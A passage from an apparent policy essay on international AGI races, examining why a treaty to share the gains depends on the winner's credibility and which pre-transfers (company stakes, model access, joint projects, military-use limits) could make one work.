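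A treaty to share the prize depends on the winner keeping its promise. A state whose AGI let it dominate everyone else could refuse to share the prize. If both states saw only a 50 percent chance that the winner would hand over the agreed 45 percent, the expected share would be about 23 percent, and the threshold in the example would fall from 220 to 37.

A treaty would therefore have to transfer something valuable before anyone won, such as stakes in the leading companies, guaranteed access to their models, or joint control of a single project. In the pact that Stafford and Trager modelled, the leader similarly shares technology while the laggard gives some up. But access to advanced models could also help a reckless laggard catch up. And a state that fears conquest would want more than money, so the treaty would also have to limit the military use of AGI. The winner would have to respect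 those limits even when its rival could no longer enforce them.
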